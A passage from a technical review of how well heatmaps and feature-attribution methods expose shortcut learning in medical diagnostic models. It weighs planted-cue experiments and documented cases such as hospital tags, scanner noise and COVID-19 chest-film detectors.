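If each version gives a consistent order, both rankings may be faithful. The hospital shouldn't conclude that the explanation software has failed or that haematocrit has become more important in the disease, and it shouldn't stop ordering the lower-ranked test on this evidence. The best display for doctors is probably a single entry for the pair with its total weight, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, and a note that the order within the pair changes on retraining. A swap between two values that are barely correlated is more suspicious, since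 it could mean that the patients or the way the laboratory records results have changed.

The engineers who maintain the model still need the separate weight it gives each of the two tests, because a faulty result from one may affect this version's predictions more than a faulty result from the other.

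## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a particular feature by planting that feature in its training data. Comparing explanations with one another can't show this. The researchers add a false cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images for one diagnosis and then train a network. Next, they add the tag to new images and check whether the network's answer changes. If it does, the network relies on the tag, and a faithful explanation should highlight it. A second network, trained without the cue, serves as a control. If its heatmap also highlights the tag, the highlighting may be a false alarm.

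### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out the design that later tests build on. One task was to sort children's hand X-rays into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty, with 12,282 films for training. The other tasks were to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In each task, they planted one of three cues in a single class: a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag read "MGH" and marked children who had not reached puberty.

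To verify that a network relied on the cue, the researchers calculated a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated the fraction that the network then assigned to the cue's class. If adding the tag made the network classify 180 of 200 such hand X-rays as "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90. They classified a network as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

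They drew heatmaps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. To compare two maps, they used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

- Known cue: how closely the shortcut model's map for an image with the cue matches an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
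- Cause for concern: how alike the two models' maps are for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map warns the viewer about the shortcut model.
- False alarm: how alike the two models' maps are for an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

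| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model's map against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

### When the viewer knows what to look for

The known-cue scores suggest that a heatmap can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects. They ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays and from 0.47 to 0.76 on the knees, and the stripes gave similar results. The user has to choose an image that contains the cue and generate the heatmap for the class linked to that cue. For example, an engineer who suspects the tag should generate the "pre-puberty" heatmap for a tagged film.

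The blur was much harder to detect. Even when the user knew about it, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand images and 0.13 to 0.31 on knee images. A blur, like a film's exposure, is hard to show on a map of locations.

### When the viewer doesn't know

If the image contains no tag, the map can't highlight one, and the viewer can only notice that something else looks odd. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods miss unknown cues. Their cause-for-concern scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. In the tag setting on X-rays, the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.39, so the shortcut model's maps did look different from the normal model's.

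A viewer might still not have spotted the fault, because two sound networks trained from different starting points can also give quite different weights, as Caraker and colleagues found with SHAP. The cause-for-concern measure doesn't account for this, so a score of 0.37 can't show whether the tag caused the difference.

A study with 200 participants is better evidence. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two groups about possible false cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among uninformed participants, the median rating of the shortcut model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median was also 3 among informed participants who saw the heatmaps.

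Informed participants who used TCAV gave the shortcut model a median of 2, the only median below 3. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names. The user has to think of testing for the tag, so TCAV doesn't help with a cue nobody suspects.

The participants rated a dog-breed model, and 52 of them were unfamiliar with machine learning, so the result may not apply to radiologists. The cause-for-concern measure is also a harsher test than ordinary use. If a hospital's own pre-puberty films carry the tag, someone who looks at enough of their heatmaps will probably see it highlighted.

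### Normal models that seem to use the tag

A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient's map matched the ideal map with a score of 0.65 for the shortcut model and 0.56 for the normal one. SmoothGrad scored 0.49 and 0.48 on knees. In the dog-breed task, the plain gradient's map matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71).

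A weakness of these scores is that an ideal map is blank except for a small tag, so another map may resemble it mainly because it is also mostly blank. The scores are good evidence that the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart by this measure, but they don't show how often a person would wrongly conclude that a normal model relies on the shortcut.

### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain useful information that people can't see. They first tested Adebayo and colleagues' measures on invented heatmaps. A perfect explanation method scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. The measures therefore hardly distinguished the two in this setting. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity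 of two random images at less than 0.00023, so the high scores for noise probably depend on how Cardozo and colleagues scaled the maps.

Their own test replaces the human viewer with a second network, a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a shortcut model. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

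The images showed simple computer-drawn shapes from two public datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
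| square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a shortcut model from a single heatmap, even when the image had no cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person to the shortcut.

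This doesn't contradict the study with 200 participants, which measured whether people notice the fault rather than whether the maps contain any trace of it. The classifier had also learned from 70 models with the same cue. A hospital wouldn't have such a collection, and anyone who could assemble one would already know what to look for. It would be more useful to show that a classifier trained on tags and stripes can recognise models with an entirely different fault.

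### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked in *Feature salience* whether heatmaps highlight a cue because the network learned it or because it stands out in the picture. They had in mind a well-known example from 2019, when Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that heatmaps for a network that recognised horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. Lapuschkin's team took this as a sign that the network relied on the watermark. They had made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

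Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks in three settings:

- Class-dependent: a translucent watermark covered the same part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures.
- Balanced: the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it gave no clue to the answer.
- Absent: no training picture had a watermark.

They confirmed that the first kind of network had learned the shortcut by testing all three on new pictures:

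| Training setting | AUROC with class-dependent watermarks | AUROC with balanced watermarks | AUROC without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-dependent network's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, while the balanced network's didn't change. A good explanation method should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the class-dependent network than in the balanced one.

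The five methods were Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. For each test picture, the researchers divided the average weight in the watermark's area by the average weight over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever way the network had been trained.

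The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio across the three settings, while whether the watermark had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. The differences between the class-dependent and balanced settings were statistically significant and in the expected direction, but far too small to notice by looking at one map.

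All three settings together explained more of the variation, between 8% and 31%. But this was mostly because networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most weight. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

The researchers then reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate. Yet Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less weight when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same in two of the three settings, which fits its formula, because bright pixels were now close to the usual reference of zero. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its edges.

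A second experiment made whole pictures lighter or darker. For every method except deconvolution, the weight on the lightness channel depended mainly on the test picture's brightness. Deconvolution did better because it gave lightness extra weight on altered pictures only when lightness had been a clue in training.

### What the watermark result does and doesn't prove

Clark and colleagues conclude that the weights depend mostly on the picture and hardly at all on what the network learned. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the network trained without watermarks had a lower AUROC on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect its output. The balanced network may have needed the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which would make those pixels a suppressor. Some weight on the watermark could therefore be faithful, in the sense that the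 output depends on the watermark, even in networks with no shortcut.

This is still a problem in practice, because someone looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the watermark pushes the answer towards "dog". The researchers took the absolute value of every weight, which removed the difference between pushing towards an answer and pushing away from it. Signed weights might have separated the networks better. The researchers also left every method on its default settings and used one standard type of convolutional network. They didn't test Grad-CAM, or versions of LIME and SHAP that cover patches of the image and run the network again.

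The concern raised by the cat and dog experiments also applies to medicine. A hospital tag is often bright lettering on a dark background, so these methods might highlight it even when the network ignores it. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag should erase it from a set of chest films and check whether the diagnoses change before concluding that the network is faulty. Clark and colleagues add that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them. A map that marks a lesion may therefore look right simply because the lesion stands out, as the watermarks did.

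In tests that use artificial lesions, the correct locations are known exactly, but a method that merely highlights conspicuous spots could still do well. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes one such test, in which software blends three to five blobs into a healthy brain scan and the network has to tell compact blobs from irregular ones. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses a generative model to insert more realistic lesions, leaving every pixel outside the chosen area unchanged. More realistic lesions make a fairer test, though real lesions can be conspicuous too.

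### Chest films with planted cues

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a planted-cue test with results more favourable to SHAP. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive films. The cue was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a dark wedge across the bottom of the image. The test films had the same cue in the same proportion, and AUROC rose towards 1 as the proportion increased, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked the worst networks highest.

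They measured the share of the cue's pixels that were among the top 10% in the heatmap, using only films where adding the cue reversed the diagnosis. SHAP did best of the five post-hoc methods. It located the tag very well but the lines poorly, possibly because the tag is small enough to fit inside one of the patches that SHAP covers. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue. Attri-Net, a network designed to be transparent, gave the most balanced results.

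These results are compatible with the watermark study. The version of SHAP that Sun and colleagues used covers parts of the film and reruns the network, so a tag gets a large weight only if covering it changes the output. Clark and colleagues' methods all instead work backwards from the score through the network's layers. But Sun and colleagues knew where the cue was, and their measure doesn't penalise a map for also highlighting other areas. Their result shows that SHAP can find a tag, but it doesn't show that a radiologist would identify the tag as the problem.

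### Brain scans without an inserted object

Researchers can avoid conspicuous cues by changing the prediction target instead of the image. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, did this with about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They took the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and subtracted the part that measurements of other regions could predict. They then trained one network to predict the remainder, which should depend on the caudate alone. When they erased the caudate from the scans, the network's predictions became almost useless.

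On brain scans, SmoothGrad consistently highlighted the right region, while Grad-CAM often missed it and LRP highlighted large areas elsewhere. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Hospitals therefore can't rely on a method's results with photographs when choosing one for brain scans.

However, the erasure check doesn't show that the model uses only what was erased. In the marker-minus-hydration example, removing the marker makes prediction impossible, yet the model also uses hydration. Similarly, a network that predicts the corrected caudate volume may need to look at the rest of the brain to make the correction. Some of the weight that Siegel and colleagues count as an error could therefore be faithful. SmoothGrad still found the target, but this possibility makes the other methods' false alarms harder to judge.

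### Pooling maps from many patients

A single map may be too noisy to reveal a shortcut that a large collection would show. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tested this with a cue that people can't easily see. They trained a network to find fluid around the lungs, using 10,000 chest films. In all but 50 of the films, patients with fluid were women and those without it were men, so the network could use signs of the patient's sex as a shortcut.

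In addition to the suspect network, the OSCAR method uses one network trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data and another trained to recognise sex. For each network, it divides the Grad-CAM maps into regions, ranks the regions by weight, and takes each region's median rank over all test patients. It then calculates how closely the suspect network's ranking follows the sex network's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking.

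For chest films, this correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added films that broke the pattern. The correlation was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. Checking whether a network's internal layers contained information about sex didn't show whether the network relied heavily on it, because the balanced network, which didn't, contained nearly as much as the one that did.

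This is one of the strongest results in favour of heatmaps, and it comes from a method that performed poorly on individual brain scans. But the auditor has to suspect in advance that sex is a shortcut, have each patient's sex recorded, and have enough data to train a balanced network. The result also shows only that the two networks emphasise the same regions, and they could still respond to different things there.

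Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, looked for shortcuts without specifying them in advance. They planted a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in skin images, a timestamp in endoscopy images, extra brightness in chest films, and noise in one lead of an electrocardiogram. Software grouped patients with similar LRP weights so a person could inspect the unusual groups. Grouping the heatmaps revealed the black circle, which always appeared in the same place, but not the rulers that dermatologists sometimes photograph beside a mole, because their position varies. Grouping the weights from one of the network's internal layers revealed both.

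Pahde and colleagues found every cue with at least one of the techniques they tried, but no single technique was best for all the cues. Very common cues, such as the timestamp, didn't always form an unusual group, because the network used them for so many patients that they looked normal. A person still has to decide whether each group reflects a fault or a rare but valid sign of disease. The researchers knew which cues they had planted, so their success doesn't show how often a hospital team without that knowledge would recognise one.

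## Documented cases in diagnostic models

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what a faithful explanation should highlight. With an ordinary diagnostic model they don't, so to say that an explanation revealed or hid the model's real basis, someone has to establish that basis in another way. Researchers have used four:

- Changing the input. They erase or swap the suspected cue and run the model again. A careful test also makes the same kind of change to a random part of the image, since any edit might disturb a network.
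- Splitting the test data. They compare the model's accuracy on patients with and without the cue, or pick test patients among whom the cue no longer predicts the disease.
- Editing images with a generative model. Software that produces realistic images adds or removes something nobody could cut out by hand, such as fluid around a lung. The risk is that it changes more than the researchers asked for.
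- Probing internal layers. A simple classifier tries to read the cue from the numbers inside the network.

Balancing the test data can show whether a network relies on the scanner or the fracture. Suppose scanner A took the X-rays of 90% of patients with a hip fracture and 10% of those without one. A network that recognised only the scanner would have an AUROC of 0.90. If researchers then chose test patients so that scanner A had taken half of the X-rays in each group, that network's AUROC would drop to 0.50, while the AUROC of a network that detects the fracture itself would not change.

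Probing is the weakest of the four because a network can encode information that it doesn't use for the diagnosis, as Achara and colleagues' balanced network did with the patient's sex.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

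The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled films, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. That is what one would expect if it used the hospital as a clue, since recognising the hospital helps only when the test includes films from both. To check, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the share at each hospital varied. They tested each network on new films from the same two hospitals and on films from Indiana:

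| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on films from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on films from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

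The heatmaps in Zech and colleagues' study came from a second network, trained to name the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. They highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left or right. The token was only the most conspicuous clue, since an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each map were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues didn't publish heatmaps of the pneumonia network, so their study doesn't show whether a radiologist would have noticed the problem there. That makes it an imperfect example of a heatmap exposing a shortcut, though it is often cited as one.

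The danger remains even when all the data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

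### Hip fractures and scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, worked with 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3% showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then matched patients without a fracture to those with one on more and more characteristics:

| How they chose the patients without a fracture | AUROC |
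|---|---|
| at random | 0.77 |
| same age and sex | 0.76 |
| also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| also similar in hospital variables, such as scanner and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

When cases were matched on all the patient and hospital variables, the network predicted fractures no better than chance. The scanner's share of this effect is unknown because the study didn't match on the scanner alone, although people often summarise the result as the network recognising the scanner. A network could identify the scanner model perfectly from the image. As a group, the hospital variables predicted fractures better without the image (0.89) than the image did. Matching only on age and sex, the usual precaution, would have missed the problem almost completely.

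The result can't be generalized to all fracture-detection models. To save time, the researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and adapted a network built for everyday photographs without retraining its main layers, so it may have been unable to detect thin cracks. They ran a similar test on a network by Gale and colleagues that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although they had fewer variables to match on.

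Reliance on such variables would matter even if they predicted fractures well everywhere. If a doctor knows that the patient has just had a fall and treats the network's score as independent evidence from the bone, the doctor counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. They documented the shortcut but didn't test any heatmaps, so their study doesn't show an explanation failing.

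In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (June 2026), Bender, Knopp and colleagues tested heatmaps on a cue of this kind, the noise that a particular scanner leaves in its images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. The 295 subjects were healthy volunteers and patients with narrowed leg arteries, scanned on two machines of the same model. The machines left different noise in the images, partly because of broken or badly timed sensors. Even after a five-step clean-up, a network could tell the machines apart with an AUROC of 1.0. When it had images at several laser wavelengths, it reached 0.98 from a square of tissue 3 mm across.

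The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease while varying the correlation between machine and disease. A correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, if one machine scanned three quarters of the patients but only a quarter of the healthy volunteers. A network trained at that correlation did well on test data with the same imbalance and steadily worse as the imbalance weakened or reversed. A network trained on balanced data did equally well on all the test sets. Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which a small study could easily reach by accident. The networks were highly prone to this bias because telling the machines apart was far easier than detecting the disease, for which the AUROC was about 0.77.

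Bender and colleagues averaged each network's HiResCAM heatmaps over a balanced set of test images. The balanced network's average map was brightest in the middle of the tissue, where they expected signs of disease. As the correlation between machine and illness rose, the bright areas moved to noisy regions deep in the tissue and to pixels above the skin, outside the patient. When the correlation was perfect, the map showed an arc matching one machine's known noise pattern.

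Heatmaps can expose a cue that nobody would spot in a single image. But the researchers had already mapped the noise and had an unbiased network for comparison. Without those, a highlighted area deep in the calf might be mistaken for a diseased artery. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might differ less.

### COVID-19 on chest films

The strongest real-world success for heatmaps comes from the first year of the pandemic. Many COVID-19 detectors learned from positive films from one collection and negative films from another, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in a journal in 2021). Its 408 positive films came mostly from figures in scientific articles, and its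 negative films came from the NIH. Its predictive performance fell by half on films from Spanish hospitals.

Heatmaps made with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of those places.

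An explanation can highlight a letter that the network doesn't use, as the watermark experiments with cats and dogs suggest, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive film and a negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film, where they tended to be in positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700.

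This is how a heatmap ought to be used. The researchers used it to choose which parts of the film to change, and the changes showed that the network depended on those parts. The maps were less helpful at the edges of the film, where the researchers had to work out for themselves that a bright edge probably reflected how the patient was positioned.

The researchers also trained a generative model to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. It altered the lungs, the letters and the brightness at the borders, and the detectors reliably changed their diagnosis. This shows that the edits included most of what the detectors used, but not how much each edit contributed. Because the edits also changed the lungs, the detectors may have learned some real pathology too.

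Testing a detector at a new hospital doesn't always reveal that it relies on the wrong features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals that weren't in their training data. A detector that relied on either could keep part of its accuracy there for the wrong reason. Training on films all from one Spanish region didn't solve the problem either, because the positive and negative films still came from separate collections.

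Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a cue, such as sharpness, can separate the positive films in a collection from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection that passes may still contain shortcuts based on cues the networks don't test. One of the three that passed was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive films, and shortcuts arose when they combined those films with negatives from elsewhere.

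*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19.

### Race and sex

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious proxies did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.55 for body mass index and at most 0.65 for age, sex, disease and build combined.

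The researchers then tried to find out where in the images the information was. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the film as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that the heatmaps highlighted, accuracy fell, but the AUROC was still at least 0.67. They called the heatmap experiments "non-contributory".

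Covering the bright regions did reduce accuracy, so the maps weren't necessarily wrong. But any heatmap makes some regions brighter than others, even when the network could make its prediction from almost any of them. A viewer would therefore believe that the information was in a particular place.

Gichoya and colleagues tested networks trained to predict race, not disease, so their study doesn't show that a diagnostic network uses race, though they suspect that such use contributes to known differences in accuracy between racial groups. Their finding also doesn't extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and poorly in other hospitals. Its experiments suggest that the race predictions relied on known differences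 between the groups of patients.

Achara and colleagues' OSCAR method, which compares heatmaps pooled over many patients, does address diagnosis, although they created the shortcut themselves by skewing the training data. Their most interesting test used the maps to repair the networks. They found the regions whose ranking followed a network trained to recognise sex, and reduced those regions' influence on the final score without any retraining. They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever combination of sex and label the network handled worst:

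| Task and network | Before | After | After using a scrambled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair colour in photographs of faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| hair colour in photographs of faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The repair worked well on faces, where the shortcut was concentrated in the lower part of the face, and the scrambled maps show that it depended on choosing the right regions. The repair barely helped on chest films. Achara and colleagues think this is because signs of sex are spread across the film, partly as the shadow of breast tissue, and because the fluid isn't always in the same place. Pooled heatmaps could therefore reveal that a network relied on sex but give little guidance on which regions to correct.

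### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known figures, which come from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A network trained on NIH films had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In an emergency department, the second figure matters because nobody has put in a drain yet.

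We would expect this gap if the network relied on the tube, but the gap doesn't prove that it did, because patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as how ill they are or how they lay for the X-ray. Erasing the tube from the same films would be a more direct test.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from chest images and medical text. They left its image network unchanged, attached 17 probes at successive depths, and trained each one to detect a collapsed lung. The last probe's AUROC was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a much smaller gap than the earlier one.

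MedCLIP may still rely on drains. The films with drains included 10,494 without a collapsed lung and 1,692 with one. If the AUROC compares only films within that group, a network that detected only drains would score 0.50 there, because every film shows a drain. A small gap is then compatible with heavy reliance on drains or with none.

The probes' confidence stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply from the thirteenth of its 16 blocks, where earlier experiments with artificial cues had found small, localised shortcuts. This was a further hint of a shortcut, but confidence rose for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, as it would if the late layers were recognising the disease. The labels were also unreliable, since three of the five films the researchers inspected had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain". The researchers describe their results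 as signs of shortcut learning, which seems right. They didn't test any heatmaps.

### Diseases that raise each other's scores

A network can also use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. Sick patients tend to have several findings at once, so the network may learn to raise its score for every disease when a film shows any abnormality. Splitting the data can't easily separate these cases, because the diseases occur together.

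In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to make six edited versions of each of a set of real, normal chest films, adding one disease per version. They then ran the original and edited films through four existing diagnostic models. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. In Ark+, the less affected of the two large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

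The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the edits. Two radiologists judged 800 edited films and found 93% realistic. For the six diseases in the final test, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. However, an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the films for most diseases, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on such a film may have been correct. This explanation doesn't apply to the hernia, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes too subtle for a person to see.

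Their next experiment makes it more believable that the original model used the shortcut. They trained a new model on both real and edited films, which largely removed the effect. Its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than a comparable model's in internal tests and improved for five of six diseases in external tests. However, because each edited film had only one added disease, the new model overcorrected and tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present.

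The study used no heatmaps, so it did not examine explanations. A heatmap of the hernia score that highlighted fluid in the lungs would have been a useful warning, and RoentMod's edited films would be a good way to test whether heatmaps provide such warnings.

### Patient records

Patient records reflect the behaviour of staff, much as scans contain noise from the scanner. A blood test at three in the morning, for example, usually means that someone was worried about the patient. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues of laboratory tests associated with death. For 68% of those tests, the timing of the order (the day, the hour and the time since the last one) predicted death better than the result did.

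A chart of feature weights can show or hide a model's reliance on doctors' decisions to order tests, depending on how the developers set up the inputs. If the time of the order is a separate feature, it gets its own bar, and a doctor can see that the model relies on it. But if a sepsis model's only relevant input is "lactate", and the software fills in the average value whenever nobody ordered the test, the model can learn to treat exactly that value as a sign that the doctor was not worried. Its SHAP chart would show a bar labelled "lactate" whether the model relied on the measured level or on the missing test, and most readers would assume the bar reflected the patient's blood.

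Checking what a model uses is easier with lab data than with images. An engineer can keep the lactate result fixed, change only the order time or the missing-value marker, and see whether the predicted risk changes. If it does, the model is relying partly on signs of the doctor's suspicion, and its warning may come too late to tell that doctor anything new.

Agniel and colleagues showed what patient records can predict, but they didn't test an explanation. Two checks on patient records came closest to doing so. In one, conditional SHAP gave weight to BMI in a mortality model that didn't have BMI as an input. In the other, SHAP outperformed random rankings on the MIMIC-IV data. Neither involved a product that a hospital was using.

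### Which cues heatmaps have shown

Heatmaps have worked best for visible cues that stay in one place, such as the letters on the COVID-19 films and the metal token on the NIH films. A person can name these small objects at a glance, erase them and test them. Heatmaps have worked worst for information that is spread over the image or invisible to people, such as race, a hospital's style of processing or the contrast of a film. In these cases, the heatmap has no particular place to mark, or people see nothing recognisable in the place it marks. Pooling many maps helped with the photoacoustic noise and signs of sex, but only because the researchers already suspected the cue.

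This pattern rests on few cases. The hip-fracture, MedCLIP and RoentMod studies did not test any explanations, so they are not evidence for or against it. The known cases probably also make heatmaps look better at finding shortcuts than they are, because a shortcut that shows up on a heatmap is easy to discover and publish, while one that leaves the heatmap looking normal may go unnoticed unless the model fails at another hospital. A model whose heatmap centres on the lungs therefore still needs the tests on matched patients.

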